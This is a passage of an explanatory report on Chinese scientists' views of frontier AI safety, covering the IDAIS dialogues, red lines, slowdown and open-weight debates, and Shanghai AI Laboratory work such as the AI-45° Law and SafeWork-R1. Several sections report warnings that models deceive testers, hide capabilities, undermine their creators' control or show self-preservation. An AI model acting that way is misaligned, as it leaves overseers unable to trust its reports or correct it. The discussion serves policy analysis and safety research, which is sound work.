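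The last of these is necessary for enforcing the rest, because a test for weapons knowledge is worthless if the model can conceal that knowledge. The line on power prohibits behaviour, which developers may discover only after it has occurred, while most of the others prohibit an ability, which developers can look for before release.

The wording is loose enough that two testers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it gave "substantial" help with a weapon or sought power "unduly". The signatories knew this, and called for methods of measurement to be developed before there was any serious chance of a model crossing a line. Under their proposal, developers would bear the burden of showing that their systems were safe, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries that failed an international audit of their rules would lose access to global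 markets.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* highlighted the signatures of Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier AI risks. Their signatures did not commit their companies to any safety measure, but two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul.

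On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials or describe anything they agreed to do, so it is weak evidence of official support.

The statement again asked companies and government funders to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, speaking for himself at a panel discussion that month, asked for at least 10 or 15 per cent. He contrasted AI with the nuclear equipment industry, which he said spent 95 per cent of its research money on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin had also proposed less than a third when he spoke alone. Both men had signed on to the higher figure, so a signature on a joint statement shows broad agreement but may not mean that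 the signatory would defend every number in it.

### Later dialogues, from Venice to London

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, covering model registration, incident reports and contingency plans. It also called for research into verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI without having to trust it. The statement dropped an earlier call to spend a third of research budgets on safety, and instead proposed that new safety funds grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research.

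The signatories' most demanding proposal would require the developer of any model above an early-warning threshold to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. But the signatories also admitted that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have had to refuse every sufficiently capable model until that science was developed.

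After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. The organisers quote him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He was well placed to know, but he was also a convener and did not name a specific policy.

The scientists had earlier described loss of control as mainly a problem for the future, but by their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the main change of tone. In their "Shanghai Consensus", the scientists called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by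 design.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of the hosts, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two of his researchers as signatories, but not Zhou. It also lists two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, whereas most earlier Chinese signatories were professors or company executives.

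The fifth and latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, and its statement was mostly about human attackers. The full text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their colleagues expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They wanted this agreement in a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

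The London statement treats loss of control mainly as a later danger and says the cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. This emphasis may reflect what the scientists found most urgent. It was probably also easier to present to Washington and Beijing, which the statement singled out as having a particular responsibility, because both governments fear terrorists and can act on that fear without believing in superintelligence.

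### The World AI Conference of July 2024

In the summer of 2024, the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai was the largest platform AI safety had yet had in China. Li Qiang was the highest-ranking official to have attended the conference, and fifteen of its forums covered AI safety and governance. Sheehan, who spoke on a panel there, told Colville that the organisers wanted to attract foreigners and show them that China was open, responsible with AI and ahead in some areas. This gave the organisers a reason to feature safety regardless of their views on the risks.

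The speakers disagreed, which is some evidence that they had not all coordinated their remarks. Zhou Bowen, in his public debut as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety and proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety would improve in proportion to capability. Yao agreed about the urgency, saying that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

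Gao Wen, however, described AGI as a distant possibility, although he had co-written the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. These views are consistent, because AGI could be deadly and still be a long way off. But someone who expects AGI in several decades can put off most safety work and its funding, while Yao and Zhou wanted the work to start immediately. Gao had lectured to the Politburo, which gave him the best-documented access to the leadership of any of the speakers, and he was the least worried about timing.

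The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the conference to release "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report it had written with a group of influential policy advisers, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. In economics, a public good is something, such as a lighthouse, that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Companies tend to produce too little of such goods because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. The report applied this idea to the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools and shared resource libraries. It proposed that governments pay for them and that an international network of safety institutions distribute them.

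The argument works well for a test that detects dangerous biological knowledge in a model, since a Chinese laboratory loses nothing when an American one runs the same test. It works less well for research that also makes models more useful. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it easier to control but also easier to sell, so a company will not want to share the method.

The phrase "global public good" moved between the foreign meetings and the Chinese debate. In October 2023 the English text of the Ditchley Park statement used it to describe AI safety, but the Chinese text said *gongtong liyi*, or "common interest". Xue's report made the economic idea its central argument. Two months later the Venice meeting put the phrase in its title, using the Chinese term for a public good in the Chinese version. At WAIC in 2025 Li Qiang called AI itself an international public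 good, which is a claim about sharing the technology and does not require anyone to pay for safety.

Later in July 2024, the party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system in the decision of its Third Plenum, a major policy meeting.

### Why the change came when it did

Improvements in AI models best explain the timing. Huang, Zeng and Yao had all raised the subject before ChatGPT, and the warnings of 2023 were not very different from those of 2021, but far more people were ready to listen. Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety also rose, from an average of six a month in the seven months from April 2023 to nearly 15 a month in the following six. The count probably exaggerates the growth in concern, because it covered only work on large models and on AI for science, and researchers had more and more large models to study.

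Gao, Yao and the officials at the CAC had all seen the same chatbots, so the chatbots alone cannot explain why their conclusions differed. Gao still thought AGI was distant, and the CAC worried about banned content.

Contact with foreign scientists had more influence on the content of the proposals. The demand for a third of research budgets and the detailed red lines both came out of joint work with Western researchers. Singer and colleagues argue that taking part in Bletchley and the extinction statement also helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. The influence of these contacts is easy to overrate. Yao was already discussing the risks in around 2020, so the dialogues did not convert him, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are likely to be worried already. Zhang Peng and Li Hang are better evidence of influence,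 because they had shown no great concern before they signed. Concordia AI also found only eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, of which two focused on frontier safety.

Official permission came gradually, and the scientists did not wait for a signal from the leadership. Zeng signed the pause letter about seven months before Xi's initiative, and BAAI held its forum four months before the initiative. They may not have needed a signal, since the 2021 norms had already endorsed human control and the leadership had no settled position for them to contradict. BAAI is unlikely to have held the forum if its funders had objected, but their consent does not show that they told BAAI to hold it.

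Permission from China's leaders explains the growth in 2024 much better. In January, at Davos, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross, two months before the scientists published theirs in Beijing. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed human control among China's aims for AI. After that, a professor or company executive who signed a statement about losing control of AI was repeating a concern the premier had raised publicly. But the leaders gave the subject little priority at home. In his annual work report that March, Li launched a programme to spread AI through the economy, and Concordia AI found no new binding rules on frontier AI in the six months to May.

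## What do the leading scientists fear, and what would they do about it?

The joint statements since 2023 record what all their signatories could accept. In lectures and interviews, China's leading scientists describe quite different dangers, and the remedies they propose do not always match those dangers.

### What could go wrong?

In Shanghai in 2024, Andrew Yao compared AI to a new species, a comparison that is hard to test. He was more specific the following June, when, according to MIRI, he warned that large models would start to deceive people when they became "sufficiently intelligent", and said that "existential risks" needed attention.

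Testers can usually find ordinary mistakes by asking more questions, but a deceptive model adjusts its answers to what they hope to see, so more questions may only bring more reassuring answers. If Yao is right, testing a model before release becomes less reliable as models improve. He did not define "sufficiently intelligent". A month later, the Shanghai dialogue said that some existing systems already tended to undermine their creators' control.

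Zeng Yi doubts that anyone knows how to solve the problem. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He said that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. In March 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was neither scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk nor "a practical way" to do it.

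The 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues called catastrophe inevitable without explaining why. The ant comparison offers a partial explanation, since people rarely hate ants but still build houses on top of them. Zeng did not quite adopt this argument, saying only that "many people believe" superintelligence would lead to competition for resources.

His 2026 claim is hard to rebut because it is about the limits of human knowledge. A critic would have to produce a method and show that it works on a system more capable than its makers. Pointing to a well-behaved chatbot would not be enough. But a government cannot learn from the claim how likely the catastrophe is, and someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could accept it without changing what they do.

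Zeng's practical proposals are more modest than his diagnosis. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report that he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 experts, for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The report proposes a UN-centred global framework for managing frontier risks. Such a framework could help countries share warnings or agree on limits, but it would not supply the missing technical method. Xue Lan, who spoke on the same panel as Sanders, complained that the many existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

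Zhang Bo thinks that making a machine intelligent means giving up some control over it, because a completely obedient machine cannot be very intelligent. He has since developed this idea in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to Logogram, he speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it "self-awareness", but added that this was unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which Logogram takes to mean something like lasting goals, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan strategically.

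If self-awareness and subjective consciousness are at all similar, Zhang's method for building a perfectly aligned machine involves creating what he fears most. It would be safer to accept a partly aligned machine and subject it to rules and tests, which is close to what he recommends. He has said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are, and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". In 2023 he called on developers of autonomous systems to build "thorough evaluations and predictions" into the design process. Logogram compares this to later rules in California and the European Union, which require developers of the largest models to set out in advance which risks they will test for and how the results will affect their safeguards.

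Zhang Ya-Qin is more worried about people using AI to make weapons than Zhang Bo, who dismissed the possibility in 2022. In a December 2025 lecture, published in March 2026 and later summarised by Concordia AI, Zhang Ya-Qin said that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium". These labels are vague. He also said that deception by models was becoming more prominent.

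His other warning was about AI agents. He expects an "internet of agents", in which programs deal mostly with one another rather than with people, and he thinks it will produce unpredictable cascading risks. Suppose one company's purchasing agent misreads a price, a supplier's agent orders materials in response, and a bank's agent then extends credit based on that order. Each agent may have done what its developer intended, and a safety test of any one alone would have found nothing wrong. Aligning each agent with its own developers or users does not remove this problem. Someone has to test the agents together, but no single company owns them all.

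Huang Tiejun has also worried about harms that build up slowly. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, which quickly change how people see a risk, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, which are hard to measure. He counts the flood of low-quality text from language models as gradual. Red lines suit sudden dangers much better, because a regulator can forbid a model from designing a pathogen, but there is no clear point at which bad text has polluted the public's sources of information.

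By mid-2026 discussion had shifted towards the threat from attackers. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Sixth Tone at that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and of protecting critical infrastructure, especially from the risks of frontier models. The London dialogue in April had also put this subject first. The focus makes sense because attackers are the most immediate threat, but Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The scientists were therefore giving more of their attention to a problem developers were already making progress on.

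### How soon?

Huang's predicted date for AGI has barely changed in a decade. In 2015 he expected it around 2045, on analogue hardware built to work like a brain. In 2024, after digital language models had taken over the field, he said that in 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do and be able to do anything they can, orders of magnitude faster. "What will be left for us to do?" he asked. He kept nearly the same date even though the technology he was extrapolating from had changed completely, which suggests that he based it more on his general faith in exponential progress than on any particular evidence about machines.

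Zhang Ya-Qin's forecast is almost the same. In the December 2025 lecture he said that truly autonomous, highly adaptive AGI would take 15 to 20 years, arriving between 2040 and 2045. He expects it to depend on breakthroughs first in "information intelligence", then in "physical intelligence" and finally in "biological intelligence", which includes brain-computer interfaces and the merging of AI with biology.

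Zhang's definition is demanding. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that can do most office work, or most AI research, could agree with him about every technical trend and still predict a much earlier date. Huang's definition is also demanding, because it requires a machine to match people at everything and to perceive the world as they do. In 2023 he already noted that AI exceeded people in some narrow ways, such as the general knowledge of language models and the precision of sensors.

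A scientist who thinks AGI is far off may still consider the risks of AI urgent. Zhang puts AGI at least 15 years away, yet he signed the London statement, which predicted that people with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. None of the misuse he warns about requires AI that can match people at everything, and loss of control may not require it either. A system that was better than people at computer security and deception could be very hard to shut down, even if it was poor at everything physical.

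Gao Wen is the prominent sceptic on timing. At WAIC in 2024 he called AGI a distant possibility, a reason for patience that Yao and Zhou Bowen, on the same programme, did not accept. More recent news complicates his position. On December 2, 2026, he spoke at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, where much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

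Gao's 2021 paper placed this development in the middle of the path to catastrophe. A reader who accepts the paper's argument and thinks the early part of that path has begun has good reason to expect an earlier date. Gao's reported remarks in Hong Kong contain no new date, but he did describe the systems he would restrict, which are much like those in his 2021 paper.

### Should anyone slow down?

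Like Zeng, Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models since then, including o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

In the same interview, Huang argued against slowing down AI development. The interviewer asked whether advancing AI's capabilities and making it safe were contradictory aims. The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun*, combines the words for "spear" and "shield", and Huang said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear because they fear its sharpness.

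The two positions can be partly reconciled. The 2023 letter asked for a limited pause, during which laboratories would develop shared safety rules, so a supporter could see it as time to build the shield. Logogram grants that a six-month pause might not blunt the spear, but calls it "certainly a break in the sharpening". Huang gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the letter. The simplest reading is that he supports a short pause for a specific purpose and opposes a general policy of restraint, but he has not said so.

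A more serious problem with his metaphor of spear and shield is that it does not fit the AI in Yao's warning, which deceives the people who made it. A spear does nothing until somebody picks it up, and the person behind the shield can see it coming. Cyberattacks are fairly similar, because a hospital can repair its software before criminals get hold of a stronger model. Defending against a deceptive AI would require a reliable way to tell what a model is really doing, and researchers cannot build one quickly if they do not yet know how.

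Huang also wants people to match their enthusiasm for developing AI with equal effort to handle its risks, though he doubts that this is realistic. His doubt weakens his case, because strengthening safety measures is an alternative to slowing development only if somebody funds the safety work. Logogram notes that BAAI, which Huang chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. He also has high hopes for AGI, which he describes as a future "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation that will help with climate change and spread into space while people watch over the earth. Anyone who expects that much from AGI will see delay as a loss.

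Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law" says that safety and capability should rise together, along a diagonal line on a graph. Logogram suspects that Zhou took the idea from a similar graph by METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, which plotted dangerous capabilities against protective measures. A laboratory that falls below the line can get back to it by doing more safety research or by holding back its models. Zhou, who has often complained that safety work lags behind, talks about doing more research. If that research fails, though, his law requires laboratories to hold back their models.

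The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence went further than its pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. When Zeng told Sanders six months later that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe, he was in effect saying that the scientific condition had not been met. Someone could agree with Zeng and still oppose the ban, perhaps because they doubted that governments could enforce it or thought that the missing knowledge would only come from building more capable systems.

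The argument became much more heated in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. This request made the proposal very hard for Chinese scientists to endorse, whatever they thought about the risks, and Chinese officials and state media treated it as an attempt to hold China back.

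The 2023 letter had been easier to sign because Chinese laboratories would have lost very little from it. By July 2026, China also stood to lose from a slowdown. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a closely watched coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

Amodei and Altman returned to the subject on November 30. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own work "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Several senior Chinese figures had a chance to reply two days later at the Hong Kong forum.

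Gao, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, was the bluntest. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "because of one concern or another". In his view, regulators should try to make systems trustworthy, and should restrict only those that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives.

The exception could cover AI that improves itself. The 2021 paper warned of systems that change their own objectives, which it called "uncontrollability of consciousness", and a system that builds its successor with little human help might well exceed its original design. If Gao would restrict such systems, he and Amodei both want limits on them, but they still disagree about who should set the limits and whether to slow other AI development.

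Gao's approach also depends on officials or companies recognising a dangerous system in time. But Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set for it. A rule that applies only to systems that cross a boundary gives little protection if nobody can detect the crossing until it has happened. This is the best argument for slowing down before the boundary, though Xue does not draw that conclusion in either report.

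Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He said AI was an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

His comparison supports more regulation than he may have meant. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, which can take years. If governments treated frontier models the same way, they would sometimes delay them for a long time. And if Xue's 2024 report was right that companies invest too little in safety, it is odd to trust market forces with it.

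Gong and Yao have a more basic disagreement about what AI is. Gong describes it as an engineering system, which engineers can inspect and correct because they designed it, whereas Yao describes it as a new species. Zhang Bo's work on neural networks is hard to reconcile with Gong's description. People design the training process but not the network it produces, so they can make a network without understanding it. Zhang thought that people had lost control of such networks when they were still crude.

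Gong asked for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to implement the notification mechanism they announced after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in September, by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. This may be the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because nobody would have to slow development. It would also provide some of the evidence Gong wants to use to set the pace of development. However, the mechanism's status was unclear at the time, and officials from the two countries do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on it in November.

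Both English accounts of the dispute rely on the *South China Morning Post*. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), a report for the official news agency Xinhua (谢, 2026), quoted the university hosts and Hong Kong's justice secretary but left out the argument about slowing down. Yao, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, who have issued some of the strongest warnings, do not appear in any of these reports, so the forum is poor evidence that Chinese scientists as a group reject restraint.

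Chinese and Western scientists were still working together on technical questions that year. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou on its steering committee, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The contributors took part as individuals, and they may agree on what to research without agreeing on how fast companies should develop AI.

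### Should anyone be able to download the best models?

Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so a slowdown that covered only their developers would not cover everyone who had downloaded the models. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, defended openness on safety grounds in February 2025, on a panel with Bengio shortly before the AI summit in Paris. She argued that more people can find and repair a system's faults when anyone can examine it, and that the secrecy of the American technology giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that researchers could spot problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

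Fu Ying was thinking of researchers who find faults and report them, while Bengio was thinking of criminals who find faults and keep them secret. In ordinary open-source software, reporting a fault often protects users, because the developers publish a fix and most users install it. With an open-weight model, however, a criminal can keep the old version forever and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer has no way to stop this or even to know about it.

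Bengio's objection is stronger for more capable models. A weak model with no safeguards is a nuisance, but one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a permanent danger, and Bengio is mainly concerned with the second kind. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* summarises a discussion in which he questioned the open distribution of powerful future systems and described signs of self-preservation in current ones. Fu Ying could accept a limit on the most dangerous models and keep her argument for the rest, although she and Bengio might then disagree about where to set the limit.

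Xue Lan's case for openness is mostly economic. In a conversation that ChinaTalk translated, he said that open source should be encouraged, and that large companies could compete on and profit from applications and products instead of the underlying model. This answers the worry that nobody will pay to develop a model they give away. It doesn't address misuse, which Xue has warned about elsewhere, so his support for openness probably has limits too.

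The government had its own reasons to favor open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that these models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed. It infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi urged his audience at WAIC to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also called for measures to prevent loss of control.

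Some Chinese scholars have tried to work out where a limit might go. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of the law school at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that open models do not urgently need regulation now but that this could change quickly, for instance after a jump in capability. As Concordia AI reports, they found that China lacked good ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where they spread. They want a permanent centre to do this, and they sort models into three tiers:

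- Low-capability models, or those with restricted distribution, carry a limited risk from dissemination.
- Models with both civilian and harmful uses carry a medium risk if their developers can control how they spread.
- Highly capable models carry a high risk if they would pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious people.

The scheme matters most for the third tier, to which a centre would have to assign a model before its release, because an assessment a month later would be too late to prevent a mistake. The scheme therefore needs the advance knowledge that Xue thinks companies may lack. Still, it is more useful than a general argument for or against openness, because it sets out what a regulator should measure. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may adopt some form of "tiered governance".

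Open weights and recursive self-improvement were both on the agenda at Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, held at WAIC in July 2026. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. Open weights make self-improvement harder to regulate. A government can enforce a legal speed limit on self-improvement, of the sort Amodei proposed, against a few large companies whose data centres it can inspect. But once a model good enough to do AI research is free to download, anyone with enough computing power can use it to develop its successor, and the government would have to find those developers before it could inspect them.

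## What has the Shanghai AI Lab contributed to safety research?

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which can do the safety research that most scientists who warn about AI can only call for. Since late 2024 its researchers have turned his "45-degree law" into a technical roadmap, trained a model that they say follows it, and tested other developers' models for dangerous abilities. The tests are the most useful of these contributions, and the law is much less precise than its name suggests.

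### The AI-45° Law

Five months after Zhou presented the idea at WAIC in July 2024, he and three colleagues published a position paper on it, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws the 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation, but they think AI development has fallen far below the line, and they call the result "crippled AI". They blame developers' habit of adding safety measures only after building a model and finding its weaknesses. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, will miss some of them. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and filters around a finished model often make it less useful.

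Yang and colleagues put "red lines" in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. They took the red lines from the Beijing dialogue of March 2024. A "yellow line" comes earlier as a warning and resembles the threshold in the Venice statement, beyond which developers would need much stronger evidence of safety.

Moving the red lines onto this graph changes their meaning. The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own, however good its safeguards were. On the graph, a system with that ability could be acceptable if it were safe enough in other ways.

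A later paper, *R²AI* (2025), treats short dips below the line as tolerable and persistent ones as a growing risk of catastrophe. It adds that being too careful, which puts a laboratory above the line, may stall innovation unnecessarily.

The bigger difficulty is that the angle of a line depends on the units on each axis. Suppose a new model can complete tasks that take a person four hours, while its predecessor could manage only one hour. The new model also refuses 83 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 80 per cent. The tangent of the angle is the gain in safety divided by the gain in capability, so the same progress can produce very different angles:

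- In hours, capability has risen by 3 and safety by 3 points. The line climbs at exactly 45 degrees.
- In minutes, capability has risen by 180 and safety still by 3. The line climbs at about 1 degree.
- In doublings of task length, capability has risen by 2 and safety by 3. The line climbs at about 56 degrees.

A developer could put this model on, below or above the line by choosing the units. Scoring both axes from 0 to 100 would not help much, because nobody knows how many points on a mathematics exam are worth one point of safety. The value of a safety point also changes along the scale. Raising the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number that get through, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent cuts that number by only 2 per cent. The AI-45° Law is a reasonable principle, but nobody can use it to measure whether a particular laboratory is doing enough.

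In July 2026, Zhou told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that people used to think of development and safety as a tug of war, but that he preferred to think of climbing a mountain, where each step up needs safe ground beneath it. This comparison is stricter than the graph, where a laboratory that falls below the line can catch up later, because a climber who steps on bad ground may not get another chance.

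The original version has at least reached officials. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre under China's economic planning agency, singled it out at WAIC in 2025 as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking, according to Concordia AI.

### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

Yang and colleagues also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" to show developers who accept the law how to make a model safer. It sorts safety techniques into three layers. They borrowed the image from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked questions about cause and effect by difficulty. The easiest questions are about associations, such as whether patients who take a certain drug tend to recover. Questions about interventions are harder, such as what will happen if a doctor gives the drug to a new patient. The hardest are counterfactual, such as whether a patient who took the drug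 and recovered would have recovered without it.

Each layer of the ladder corresponds to one of Pearl's questions:

- **Approximate Alignment (association).** Developers fit a model to examples of good behaviour. The techniques are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers, and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data, such as private information.
- **Intervenable (intervention).** People or other AI systems check and correct the model. This layer includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers alter a model's internal parts to see how its behaviour changes.
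- **Reflectable (counterfactual).** The model examines its own choices and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Yang and colleagues include "value reflection" here, along with world models, which let a system predict the effects of its actions.

They also defined five levels of trustworthiness. At the perception level, a system interprets information accurately. At the reasoning level, it reaches conclusions by steps that people can follow and check. The decision-making level mainly concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world. At the autonomy level, a system keeps to its goals and ethical limits while running itself, and at the collaboration level, it works reliably with people and other AI systems. The higher levels depend more on the Reflectable Layer. In December 2024, Yang and colleagues put models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen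 at the perception level. They put OpenAI's o1 at the reasoning level because it checked policy and safety to some extent as it reasoned.

These levels mix up what a system does with how far people can trust it. A robot that makes decisions is harder to make trustworthy than a chatbot that answers questions, but that does not make the robot more trustworthy. Zhou separated the two better in July 2025, when he proposed a scale from L1 to L5 with safety requirements for each level of capability. He said that an L4 system, which he called an "Architect", could outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and would need to be able to reflect as it evolved.

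Logogram questions where the ladder places some techniques. Machine unlearning is in the lowest layer and learning from human feedback is in the middle one, although both often involve adjusting a model so that it stops behaving badly. The ladder also presents "counterfactual interpretability" as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability, but the term usually refers to methods for explaining traditional machine learning, while mechanistic interpretability developed specifically to study large neural networks. Logogram also points out that mechanistic interpretability and "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems too capable for people to check unaided, are research goals more than finished tools that a developer can simply apply.

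The misplacements probably come from the analogy itself, because the layers differ in who or what does the causal reasoning. In mechanistic interpretability, a researcher intervenes on a model and studies the result, while in the Reflectable Layer the model itself reasons about the alternatives. Pearl's ranking applies to what a single reasoner can work out, so it gives no reason to think that a model's reflections are a more advanced safeguard than a researcher's experiments.

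A model that predicts the effects of its actions can avoid harming people by accident, but it can also predict what its testers will notice. If Andrew Yao is right that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, developers should not rely on those models' reflections. Yang and colleagues want both "exogenous" safeguards, which check a system from outside, and "endogenous" ones, which are built into it. But the levels they propose depend more on reflection as systems become more autonomous, which is when outside checks would matter most.

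### SafeWork-R1

Zhou has called for a move from "making AI safe", which means adding protections to an existing system, to "making safe AI", which means designing a system to be safe from the start. According to Logogram, he has presented the laboratory's SafeWork projects as his main effort in this direction. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the best known of them, a model that reasons about text and images.

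The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained three models, called verifiers, to grade its answers for safety, values and knowledge. They collected 45,000 examples combining images and text for the safety verifier, and added 20,000 ordinary requests so that it would not reward a model for refusing everything. The knowledge verifier marks down correct answers that were only guesses.

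SafeWork-R1's training had four stages:

1. The model studied long worked examples of reasoning, many of them produced by more capable models.
2. It practised general problems through reinforcement learning, and then general, safety and ethical problems together. The researchers chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder tasks.
3. It learned to reason more briefly. Reasoning models often write out harmful details on the way to a harmless answer, so a shorter train of thought has fewer opportunities to go wrong.
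4. It learned to search for information, read it, and state how confident it was in its answer.

The laboratory reported higher scores than the original model's on most tests of both safety and capability:

| Test | What it measures | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Safe responses to harmful requests with images | 70.4% | 92.0% |
| SIUO | Safe responses when harmless-looking inputs could lead to unsafe answers | 38.2% | 90.5% |
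| XSTest-Safe | Willingness to answer harmless requests | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| FLAMES | Harmless responses to adversarial prompts in Chinese | 39.1% | 65.3% |
| Olympiad | Competition-level reasoning | 40.4% | 59.9% |
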